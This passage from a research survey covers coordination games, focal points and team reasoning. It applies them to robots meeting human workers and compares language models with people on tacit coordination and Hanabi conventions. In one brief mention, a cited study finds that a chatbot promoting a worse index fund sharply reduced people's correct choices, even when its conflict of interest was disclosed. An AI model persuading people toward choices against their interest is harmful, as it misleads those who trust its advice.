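| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% |

When all three names were obscure, coordinators used the odd one out more than guessers did, with a normalised index of 1.41. When all three were famous, the index was 0.98, so coordinators did no better than chance. Yet nearly everyone could identify Shanghai as the odd one out when told to look for it. The famous presidents seem to have kept people from using a solution they could easily see.

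A second experiment with photographs gave similar results. When the options were three women and one man, all unknown, 57% of coordinators chose the man. When all four were celebrities, 35% did. When the man was unknown and the women were famous, 25% chose him.

These results give less support for team reasoning than those from Amsterdam. People seem to reason as a team only when the options are dull enough, at least among students in one business-school laboratory. For a robot, the results suggest that a distinctive tray in the middle of the bench will work better as a meeting point if nothing else on the bench draws attention.

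### Games in which the theories disagree

Bardsley and Ule designed a game to separate team reasoning from the version of cognitive hierarchy in which level-0 players choose at random. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that amount. If they choose different numbers, each loses the larger of the two.

Team reasoning recommends 10, which pays most if both choose it. But 10 is a terrible choice against a partner who picks at random. It wins 10 a tenth of the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 8. In general, choosing i against a random partner earns

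(i − i(i − 1) − [(i + 1) + … + 10]) / 10

on average. The best choices are 2 and 3, each with an average loss of 5.2.

Forty-four people in Amsterdam played the game both with a partner who chose freely and with one whose number a computer had drawn at random. With a free partner, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. With a random partner, only 14% chose 10. Most people evidently didn't expect a free partner to choose at random. The most common answer with a random partner was 1, which is a worse choice than 2. Both carry the same chances of losing each amount from 2 to 10, but a match on 2 wins 2 instead of 1.

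People might choose 10 just because it is salient. In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule therefore kept the numbers 1 to 10 but changed the payoffs so that the best match for the pair was 7, 8 or 5. Participants had to work out which, and some of the sums were awkward. In each version, the best number was the most common choice, picked by 46% to 50% of participants.

People were more cautious with a human partner than with a computer that always chose the best number for the pair. Of the 35 people who changed their answer between the two conditions, 26 chose a lower number with the human. A cognitive hierarchy would predict this if people doubt each other's arithmetic. But the effect was small, and 83% of those who chose the best number with the computer also chose it with the human.

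The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people coordinate by responding to random choice. They don't rule out the salience-based version of cognitive hierarchy, which Bardsley and Ule accept as an explanation for some other games. In every game tested, one match paid more than all the others, so the experiments show how people find the best option rather than how they choose among equals.

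A more recent test gave people a selfish reason not to coordinate. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports 24 games in which two players claimed valuable discs scattered on a grid. Each player received the value of the discs that only they claimed. Claiming every disc therefore never earns a player less than claiming fewer, whatever the partner does, but if both players claim every disc, they get nothing. Theories based on individual best responses predict that everyone will claim everything. Team reasoning predicts that the players will divide the discs as equally as possible without leaving any unclaimed.

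Depending on the game, 35% to 63% of the 100 participants claimed everything, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one of the shares that team reasoning predicts, and they were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones. This is hard to explain by individual best responses alone. A wish to be fair could also lead people to claim less than everything, but it wouldn't explain why they preferred the nearer discs.

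Neither theory accounts for all of this evidence. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) suggest in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* that people may use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the game, and that researchers don't yet know which is the default.

### A small conflict of interest

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) compared games in which both players earn the same from a match with games in which they don't. In the simplest game, two students each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they chose the same letter. In the equal version, both received $5 for a match on either letter. In the unequal versions, one player received more for a match on X and the other for a match on Y.

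| Payoffs for a match | Share choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents removed the advantage of the salient label. The pairs then did worse than if they had flipped coins. To see how, let x₁ be the share of player 1s who chose X and x₂ the share of player 2s who did. The chance of a match is

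x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

If there were equal numbers in each role, an average of 52% and a match rate of 38% imply that about 77% of players in one role and 27% in the other chose X. The lower share belongs to the players who would have earned the extra ten cents on X. Players in both roles tended to choose the option that favoured their partner, perhaps because each expected the other to insist, and so they often failed to match. With a difference of $1 or $5, most people chose the option that favoured themselves, which also led to mismatches.

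Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found broadly the same pattern with other amounts of money. Raising the stakes helped people coordinate when the payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal.

Crawford and colleagues printed the payoffs next to each option on the answer sheet, which may have drawn attention to the conflict. Focal points keep somewhat more of their effect when the game looks like a division of goods. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment played on a nine-by-nine grid, where each player had a home square and both could see two discs. If they claimed different discs, each kept what they had claimed, and otherwise they got nothing. In some games each disc lay near one player's home, while in others the positions gave no such clue. The table shows the average share of the available money that players earned.

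| Values of the two discs | No clue from position | Each disc near one player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

Nearness still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, but the benefit had almost gone at 10 and 1.

Unequal payoffs can make players want different outcomes, and they leave one player with less. Another experiment in Isoni and colleagues' survey separates these two effects with a "pizza night" game. A couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and the same partner will enjoy the meal more at either one, so the payoffs are unequal but the couple don't disagree about where to meet. People coordinated better in this game, even when one player received 17 and the other 4, than when their interests conflicted, but not as well as when payoffs were equal. Conflict of interest is therefore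 the main obstacle to coordination, though inequality also makes it somewhat harder.

The possibility of a conflict can also weaken a focal point. In a version of the disc game where players didn't know which disc was worth more to whom, they claimed the nearer disc less often than when they knew all payoffs were equal. A worker and a robot may be in this position when they first meet, because the worker may have no preference between sides but may wonder whether the robot works better on one of them.

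Coordination isn't always easier when only one person has a preference, and an indifferent partner can't be relied on to guess what the other person wants. Isoni and colleagues report an experiment with two possible matches. One pays the first player 7 and the second player 6, and the other pays both players 6. Only 60% of people in each role chose the match that the first player prefers, even though the second player loses nothing by choosing it. A random pair therefore had a 52% chance of matching.

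The order of moves can help players coordinate when the labels don't. In one game with a strong conflict of interest, players reached the outcome that favoured one particular player in 19% of cases. When that player moved first, the figure rose to 62%, even though the other player couldn't see the move. Moving first seems to have made that player stand out, and both players used this to decide whose preference to follow.

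### Higher stakes and the prospect of loss

A worker may think harder about a handover when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, Poulsen and Saral (2018) studied the effect of the stakes in a game with two paper slips, marked A and B. Each player put one slip in an envelope, and both earned £5 or £15 if they chose the same letter.

In another condition, the experimenters described the same payoffs as losses. Players received a voucher for £10 or £30 at the start, then lost half of it if they matched and all of it if they didn't.

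| | Chose A, described as gains | Chose A, described as losses |
|---|---|---|
| £5 for a match | 83% (40 of 48) | 80% (43 of 54) |
| £15 for a match | 98% (47 of 48) | 85% (44 of 52) |

At the higher stakes, a random pair would match 96% of the time under the first description and 73% under the second. The difference at the lower stakes could have been due to chance. Poulsen and Saral had expected people to coordinate better when they faced a possible loss. They took the gain results from Parravano and Poulsen's earlier sessions, so something else about those sessions may have contributed to the difference.

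When explaining their choices at the higher stakes, 48% of players who saw gains mentioned that A stood out, compared with 27% of those who saw losses. The share who said they had chosen at random rose from 15% to 27%. Losses may have made people less likely to notice the focal point or less confident that their partner would use it.

Across all conditions, 83% of the people who said they had chosen at random had chosen A. People can follow a focal point without being able to report it, so a worker's choice may still have been predictable even if they say they "just picked a side".

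### What these choices tell a reward learner

The people in these experiments were probably indifferent, or very nearly so, between options like X and Y. Isoni and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to choose a label because they like it, and the ten-cent game supports this. If players had chosen X in the equal version because they liked it, those who earned an extra ten cents on X should have chosen it at least as often as before. They chose it much less often, so their choices must have depended on what they expected their partners to do.

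When the names are familiar, someone who picks Lincoln over Washington may admire Lincoln more. But since neither choice has a downside, an inclination too weak to affect any other decision can determine which name they pick. Wolff (2017) makes a similar point about strategic players, who may act as if they had no incentives when they are indifferent between their options. Salience would then determine their choice too.

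Reward learning therefore requires information about whether people were choosing alone or trying to match someone. In the cognitive hierarchy example, 60% of workers reached right when they were choosing alone and 92% when they had to coordinate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% implies a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and 92% implies a gap of about 2.44. The workers' tastes are the same in both cases, and the larger gap comes almost entirely from their expectations about each other.

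A small conflict of interest can reverse the learner's conclusion. In the ten-cent game, the players who earned more on X chose Y about 73% of the time. A learner that ignored their expectations would infer that they preferred the outcome that paid them less.

When a robot is choosing its own action, data from people trying to coordinate are more useful than data from people choosing alone. With the Amsterdam list, a robot that chose Mannheim would have matched 44% of the coordinators, although only 17% of the guessers expected anyone to pick it. The data should also come from the people the robot will work with. Isoni and colleagues describe a study in which Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a salient label that led to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more when the label led to an equal one.

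Even good data on pairs of people may not predict how a person behaves with a robot. Bardsley and Ule's participants mostly stopped choosing 10 when they knew a computer had picked their partner's number at random. A worker who thinks a robot's movements are arbitrary may similarly stop looking for a focal point, while one who thinks the robot is trying to coordinate with them may keep using it. A worker's suspicion that the robot, or the firm that owns it, benefits from one side could also undermine the focal point, as the ten cents did.

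### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two theories are hard to separate because the existing experiments changed several things at once or used games in which one match paid more than the rest. A decisive experiment would use pure coordination games and give the same lists of options to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each list would contain an odd one out that people rarely pick when choosing alone. Half the lists would use famous names and half obscure ones.

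The researchers would assign people at random to one of four tasks:

- pick any option
- match somebody who did the first task
- match somebody who did the second task
- match somebody who is also trying to match you.

The first three tasks reproduce levels 0, 1 and 2 of a cognitive hierarchy. If cognitive hierarchy theory is correct, choices in the fourth task should roughly match some mixture of the first three groups' choices. Team reasoning predicts a jump towards the odd one out in the fourth task, because it is the only task in which both partners have the same aim. If the jump appeared in both cities but only with obscure names, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's explanation would be right. If it appeared in Amsterdam but not in Nottingham, the difference would be due to the participants.

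Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that 64% of coordinators chose Tianjin from the obscure list, compared with 46% of guessers. The experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Researchers could apply the small-bonus test for indifference at the same time, by repeating the picking task with a few extra pence for one randomly chosen option. Bardsley and Ule also suggest collecting evidence about how people think, since different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same choice. Written explanations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they would need careful handling. In Poulsen and Saral's study, two assistants who sorted the explanations agreed only moderately about which ones mentioned that A stood out.

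How people choose would affect how designers program a robot to meet strangers. If people follow a cognitive hierarchy, the robot should learn which options they prefer when they choose alone and go to the most popular one. If they use team reasoning, it should look for the option that differs from all the others, even if nobody would pick it when choosing alone.

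## Whether AI systems find the same options obvious as people do

A designer could let the robot go to whichever option its own model favours instead of collecting data on people's choices. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might tend to choose the options that stand out to people. If so, a robot could often meet strangers without speaking to them first. It could also learn an existing convention from fewer observations, because its first guess would usually be right.

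### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Two groups can each coordinate well among themselves and badly with each other. Suppose that 90% of robots go left and 90% of people go right. Two robots then match 82% of the time, and so do two people, but a robot and a person match only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). In general, if people choose option j with probability pⱼ and robots choose it with probability qⱼ, a person and a robot match with probability

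Σ pⱼqⱼ.

Most studies measure how often models match each other, which reveals little about this sum. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match a partner and some had to differ from one. People were paired with other people. For the models, the table shows how often two independent copies of the same model agreed.

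| Task | Two people agreed | Two copies of a model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model gave matching answers far more often than people did, but mainly because their answers were similar even without an instruction to match. That instruction raised agreement by 14 percentage points for models and 17 for people, though it lowered agreement for three of the 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4. Different models also gave the same answer 36% of the time when they had no reason to match.

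People probably share some of the models' focal points. The models chose the number 1 only 6% of the time when any positive number would do, but 79% of the time when they had to match. Mehta and colleagues had found the same shift towards 1 in people.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham tasks

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared models with people more directly. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and another 50 or so in Nottingham (14 questions per city). The models did the same picking, guessing and coordinating tasks as the people, and answered each question 90 times with the options in three random orders.

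The main analysis covers seven open-weight models: three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and GPT-oss in two sizes. The table gives the normalised coordination index, on which 1 is the level expected by chance, for people and for the Llama and Qwen families. The last two columns show the results after Aharon and colleagues added a prompt about local culture.

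| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary prompt, models within a family coordinated about as well as people or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, they remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better in Nottingham. The families therefore differ in what they treat as obvious.

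### What stands out to a model

The individual questions show how the choices differ:

| Options | What people chose when thinking of a partner | What models chose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually whichever came first in the list |
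| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |

Aharon and colleagues also sorted the answers by what made them stand out. An option might have a property that no other option had, lack one that all the others had, lie in the middle of the set, or be the largest or smallest. In Amsterdam, when people had to coordinate, they moved towards the option that lacked a property the others shared, as they did with Mannheim. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options, while people used a wider range of cues.

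Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve its results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. The list was in random order, so the first option was no more likely than any other to be a partner's choice.

Order can be a useful cue if both players see the same one. In an example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "Alpha" over "Beta" because it came first in both the alphabet and the description. People might well do the same, since most of Poulsen and Saral's participants chose the slip marked A over the one marked B. But a robot at a workbench may list the sides in an order that exists only in its software.

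### Telling the model who its partner is

The ordinary prompts described each model's partner as another language model, so the models didn't have to predict what people would choose. The culture prompt described the partner as human and both players as being from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), and it instructed the model to consider what people from there would like. With the culture prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week.

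This prompt can also lead a model to rely too much on local detail. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. The prompt didn't help on the question about American states and Ontario. A different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, raised the models' index to 2.86, almost equal to people's 2.88, but the models chose Ontario, while people had chosen Florida. A robot with this prompt would rarely match a person, even though it would match other robots about as often as people match each other.

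To measure how well people's answers match those of GPT-oss-120B, Aharon and colleagues combined the two sets and recalculated the index. With the ordinary prompt, the combined set scored 0.54 lower than people's answers alone on the Amsterdam coordination tasks and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a person and the model would match. If the mixture is half human, two random answers are both human a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one of each otherwise. The mixture's index is therefore

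¼H + ¼M + ½X,

where H is the index for people, M is the index for the model and X measures matches between the two. In Amsterdam, H is 1.85 and the mixture scores 1.31. M can't be below 1 on average, so X is at most about 1.2. In Nottingham, the same calculation gives at most about 1.03. People and the model would have matched little more often than chance, even though people matched each other about twice as often as chance.

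The culture prompt reduced the losses to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Part of this gain may come from the model's answers becoming more consistent, which also raises the mixture's score. If GPT-oss-120B was as consistent as the Llama models in the table, X rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 in Amsterdam and from 0.3 to 1.0 in Nottingham. The prompt would then have removed a systematic mismatch without producing much real agreement.

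The information about place and culture may be the useful part of the prompt. Ballestero and colleagues told some models only that they were playing with "another person". This changed how the models wrote about their partner but had little effect on how often they agreed.

### Sharing discs with people

GPT-oss did better in a game where position was the main cue. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board and decide which of them should get each disc on the board. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of 93 university students.

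| Pair | Combined payoff over all games |
|---|---|
| Two people | 51.5 |
| A person and GPT-oss | 60.8 or 61.3, depending on the model's side |
| A person and a program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 65.6 or 75.7 |
| A person and a program that claims everything | 26.4 or 29.6 |

The larger GPT-oss model mostly avoided disputes by dividing the discs much as the cooperative program did. With the ordinary prompt, replacing the smaller model with the larger one raised the person's average payoff from 18.8 to 32.0. The model's own average payoff barely changed, at 28.5. More reasoning again made no reliable difference.

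This result is encouraging for a robot at a bench, where distance is a cue that both sides can see. But the students' choices were fixed in advance, and a program with a one-line rule did better than the model. The model's tendency to give discs away may also explain some of its success, since a player who avoids conflict can do well without knowing what the other player finds obvious.

Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where 65 missing hikers were found, using a terrain map. Prompting the models to consider landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was found near a salient feature, the prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 had seen the true locations when it made this judgement, so a rescuer couldn't know beforehand when to use the prompt.

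### Results on newer models

The open-weight models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025. Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the city tasks, but they based their explanations on models whose full reasoning was visible. Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 and used no models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and its contemporaries.

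*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in one-shot games without communication, where the models were told that their partner was a copy of themselves. The researchers rotated the labels so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like coordination. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, because identical models tended to make the same choice.

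Other tests are less informative about focal points. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only one of the six coordination games was specifically about focal points, and the newest models played only against fixed strategies. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), seven models had to resolve conflicts over which agent would take which goal. Teams using Gemma 4 models finished close to the best possible time, while teams using Llama models were slower than a simple greedy method.

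An informal forum experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, asked five models from different companies to match one another on 75 prompts. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but GPT-5, which did best overall, matched an average of only 1.84 of the other four models per prompt.

None of these newer tests included human partners. They also didn't include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the models that coordinated best as coding agents in Chirra and colleagues' study.

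### The convention gap in Hanabi

Hanabi provides a more detailed comparison. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced the measure that Fukushima and Puphal later used:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

The prediction uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Suppose a player's card could be any of eight unseen cards, three of which would fit the piles on the table. The predicted chance of failure is then 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail on only 5% of such plays, the gap is 57.5 percentage points.

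Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, partners' choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and players use only what they have seen and heard in the game. A positive gap therefore suggests that partners convey something more, but it doesn't measure how much or prove that they share a convention.

In the 425 games between people, the predicted failure rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. Fukushima and Puphal compared this gap with those of off-belief learning agents at five levels. Level 1 agents read hints almost literally, and agents at each higher level infer more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. People had a larger gap than level 5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.5 points per game compared with 24.2, so the gap doesn't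 measure skill.

The total hides both close agreement and a large difference:

| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All plays | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| Playing a card straight after a colour hint touches it | 40.9 | 40.3 |
| Playing a card straight after a colour hint touches a different card | 61.3 | 13.7 |
| Playing a card straight after a number hint touches a different card | 41.1 | 10.3 |

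People and agents both learned to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card it touches. People also used hints about one card to convey something about another. In a technique called the finesse, a player hints at a card that can't be played until a missing card goes down first. The partner infers that they hold the missing card in an agreed position and plays it, although no hint has touched it. Across 193 plays of an untouched card straight after a colour hint to another card, taking the hints literally predicted a 69.6% failure rate, but people failed only 5.7% of the time.

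The level 5 agents almost never made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents may be unable to learn this convention when their training interprets each hint as if it came from a fixed earlier policy. A second collection of 1,858 games showed the same pattern, with an overall gap of 27.6 points.

Both collections come from the online community that publishes and teaches the H-group conventions. Even pairs who appeared together in only one game, and had each played at most two games in the data, had a gap of 22.1 points, so they seem to have learned the conventions before they met. The figures therefore describe people who have studied a system, and untrained players might never think of the finesse. A robot that fails to understand the finesse may still treat the same options as obvious as an ordinary person does.

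The conventions also depend on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 228 people played with three rule-based programs. The gap was 24.1 and 20.2 points with the two programs that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, but only 6.2 with the one that didn't. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. People playing with other people had a gap of 46.2 points on such cards.

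### Whether copies of human players keep human conventions

Developers often test agents with programs that imitate people, because tests with real people are expensive. Fukushima and Puphal trained one such program, a clone, on 1,700 human games to find out whether it kept the human conventions. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level 5 agent for 500 games.

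The clone learned the common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint touched that card, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. But when the colour hint had touched a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. For newest cards that no hint had touched, the gap was −32.0 points and 95.5% of the plays failed, so the clone had not learned when to play untouched cards.

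The choice of partner complicates this result because a level 5 agent rarely gives a hint meant to point to another card. Even a perfect copy of a human player could therefore misread its hints. As a control, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone of level 5 on the same amount of data. With the same partner, this clone reproduced most of level 5's pattern, but its gap on untouched newest cards was only 2.6 points, compared with 23.5 for level 5 itself. This suggests that rare situations are hard to learn by imitation, but it doesn't separate that problem from the effect of an unfamiliar partner. Testing the human clone with experienced people would separate the two.

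Clones copy their source more closely when they have more data, and with 20,000 games a clone of level 5 reproduced its source's pattern almost exactly. The stand-ins in Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark learned from far more human games and had additional training, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't test them. They may have kept the finesse, but a high average score with them wouldn't show that they had.

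A robot that watches people play would also have to wait for examples. Plays that follow a colour hint to a different card make up 2.6% of human plays, or roughly one every two games at about 21 plays per game.

### What nobody has measured

No study here pairs people live with current models on pure coordination tasks. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and models the same 12 questions, so the raw answers could be used to estimate Σ pⱼqⱼ for each question. But the people answered for a human partner and the models answered for another model. Aharon and colleagues' mixture has the same limitation, and its human answers are more than 15 years old.

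A live experiment would need to vary what each side knows about the other, because people may change their choice when they learn that their partner is an AI system. On the list that begins with Colorado, a person who has heard that models favour the first option might choose Colorado, while a model that knows its partner is human might choose Florida. They would then fail to coordinate even though each had correctly predicted the other's usual choice.

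## Whether people follow a proposed convention

A spoken proposal would spare a person and an AI system from predicting each other only if the person follows it. The calculation for the workbench assumed that 95% of strangers would. To study how people respond to suggestions, economists since the early 1990s have given players of coordination games advice they are free to ignore. Between a third and nearly all of the players followed it, depending mainly on what following it cost them and what they expected their partners to do.

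In most of these games, unlike in the handover, players had a reason to prefer some options over others. The experimenters usually suggested an option that paid both players less than another one did, or that favoured one player over the other. The results show how often people follow a suggestion when at least one player has a reason not to, and may understate how often they would follow one when the options are equally good for them.

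### Suggestions that pay a little less

Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties*, used a game in which two players each choose a, b or c. A match on a earns each player 6 points, a match on b earns 5, a match on c earns 4, and a mismatch earns nothing. The players' interests don't conflict, but both prefer a match on a. All 20 people who played without advice chose a. When the experimenter advised both players to choose b, 9 of 18 did.

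Kuang and colleagues cite similar results from two earlier experiments. *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992) used much the same game, and 48% of players followed the experimenter's suggestion to choose b. *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play* (Brandts and Macleod, 1995) used a different game, and 31% of players followed a suggestion that led to the worse equilibrium.

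These suggestions did harm. If a player expects the partner to choose b with probability q and a otherwise, choosing b earns 5q on average and choosing a earns 6(1 − q). Following the advice to choose b is better only if q is above 6/11, or about 55%. Only half the players followed it, so players had good reason to doubt their partners. If a large group splits evenly between a and b, the average payoff is 2.75 points, whereas the players without advice all earned 6. A robot that suggests passing on the left in a workshop where everyone already passes on the right could cause the same confusion.

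Suggestions can also help people reach a better outcome they would otherwise miss. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, players could coordinate on a rewarding but risky option or on a safer one that paid less. Most failed to reach the better outcome without a suggestion, but most always reached it with one. It made no difference whether the suggestion was fully common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge". This is encouraging for the use of robots to suggest conventions in a noisy workshop, where a worker may not be certain that everyone heard the same thing.

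### Advice from somebody with a stake

Kuang and colleagues then tested whether the adviser's motive matters. They added a third person, who made no choice but earned 5 points if both players chose b and nothing otherwise. Some pairs received no advice, some received it from this third person, and some received it from a neutral student who had given it a few days earlier for a fixed fee. The table shows the results for people playing their first round.

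| Source of the advice to choose b | Players who chose b | Pairs that matched on b |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 61% (11 of 18) | 33% |
| The third person | 63% (20 of 32) | 31% |
| A neutral student | 81% (26 of 32) | 75% |

Many people chose b without any advice, probably because it cost each player only one point (worth 50 cents) and gave the third person five. Advice from the third person had almost no effect on the share of people who chose b, while the same advice from a neutral student raised it by about 20 percentage points.

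Players lost money by rejecting the third person's advice. Because 63% of players chose b, those who chose it earned about 3.1 points on average, while those who chose a earned about 2.3. The advice was just as useful for coordinating even though the adviser was self-interested, but each player had to consider whether the other would distrust it.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between 63% and 81% only just reached significance in a one-tailed test. The difference in matches was partly luck, since random pairs would match on b about 38% and 66% of the time given the individual choices. Players were also told in the instructions that the neutral student "understood the game very clearly", which may have made that advice more persuasive. When people had already played a round without advice, 15 of 18 followed the third person, about the same share as followed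 the neutral student in the main comparison.

A smaller result from the same study may be more relevant to indifference, because players had a reason to choose either option, a for their own earnings and b for the third person's. Two of the six neutral students recommended a instead of b, and Kuang and colleagues used this advice in two separate sessions. In those sessions, 95% of players followed it, although only 39% chose a in the same game without advice.

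People may be less wary of an AI adviser's motives than a human's. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice. Paid human advisers had less influence. Participants were choosing for themselves, so they didn't have to consider whether anyone else trusted the advice. The chatbot could also give arguments for a fund, while Kuang and colleagues' advisers could only circle a letter.

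Disclosure may therefore do little to protect the friends whose assistant earns a commission from one restaurant.

People don't always follow advice that is meant to help them. In an online experiment with 2,600 people, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) tested recommendations designed to maximise a group's welfare. The recommendations only partly revealed each person's own benefits. They did no better than giving people full information, even when individual and group interests agreed, because too few people followed them.

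### Doubts about the partner

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) studied recommendations in Chicken, a game with a conflict of interest. Each player either defects or cooperates. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 3. If both cooperate, each gets 7, and if both defect, each gets nothing. The 192 participants played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents.

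Duffy and Feltovich drew the recommendations from four different lotteries, whose odds the players knew. Without recommendations, the equilibrium in which both players randomise pays each player 5.4. The last column of the table shows how often players would have matched the recommendation by chance if they had ignored it and randomised as in that equilibrium.

| Type of recommendation | Average payoff if both obey | Recommendations followed | Expected by chance |
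|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| "Nash" | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| "Very good" | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |
| "Bad" | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |

Players would have earned the most if both had followed the "very good" recommendations, but each had a reason to disobey. A player who heard "cooperate" knew that the partner had heard the same with probability 8/9. If the partner obeyed, cooperating would earn about 6.6 on average and defecting would earn 8. With the "bad" recommendations, each player did best to obey if the partner obeyed, but both would have earned more by randomising.

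People therefore mostly follow a recommendation when it is in their interest and improves on what they could achieve without it, not just because it appears on the screen. "Let's use the right" meets both conditions at the bench. Even the good recommendations had limited benefits in Chicken, because both players followed them in only 53% of rounds. Average payoffs were 5.44 with them and 5.39 without any recommendations.

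Another experiment with a version of Chicken helps explain why people disobey. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) used recommendations that would have earned each player about 31 points on average, compared with about 20 from randomising. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players followed them roughly 80% of the time. Cason and Sharma then replaced one player in each pair with a computer program that always followed the recommendations, and the human players followed them closely enough to produce the intended equilibrium.

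One possible explanation is that people don't mind when a program earns more than they do. To check this, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which another person received the program's earnings. People still followed the proposed convention, so the main obstacle had been doubt about whether their partner would follow it.

A robot that proposes a convention has an advantage because it is both the adviser and the partner. A worker who hears "I'll use the right" only has to believe that the robot will do so. The advantage shrinks if the robot proposes a convention for the whole workshop. Each of twelve workers would then have to guess whether the other eleven will follow it when they pass tools to one another.

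### When a suggestion favours one player

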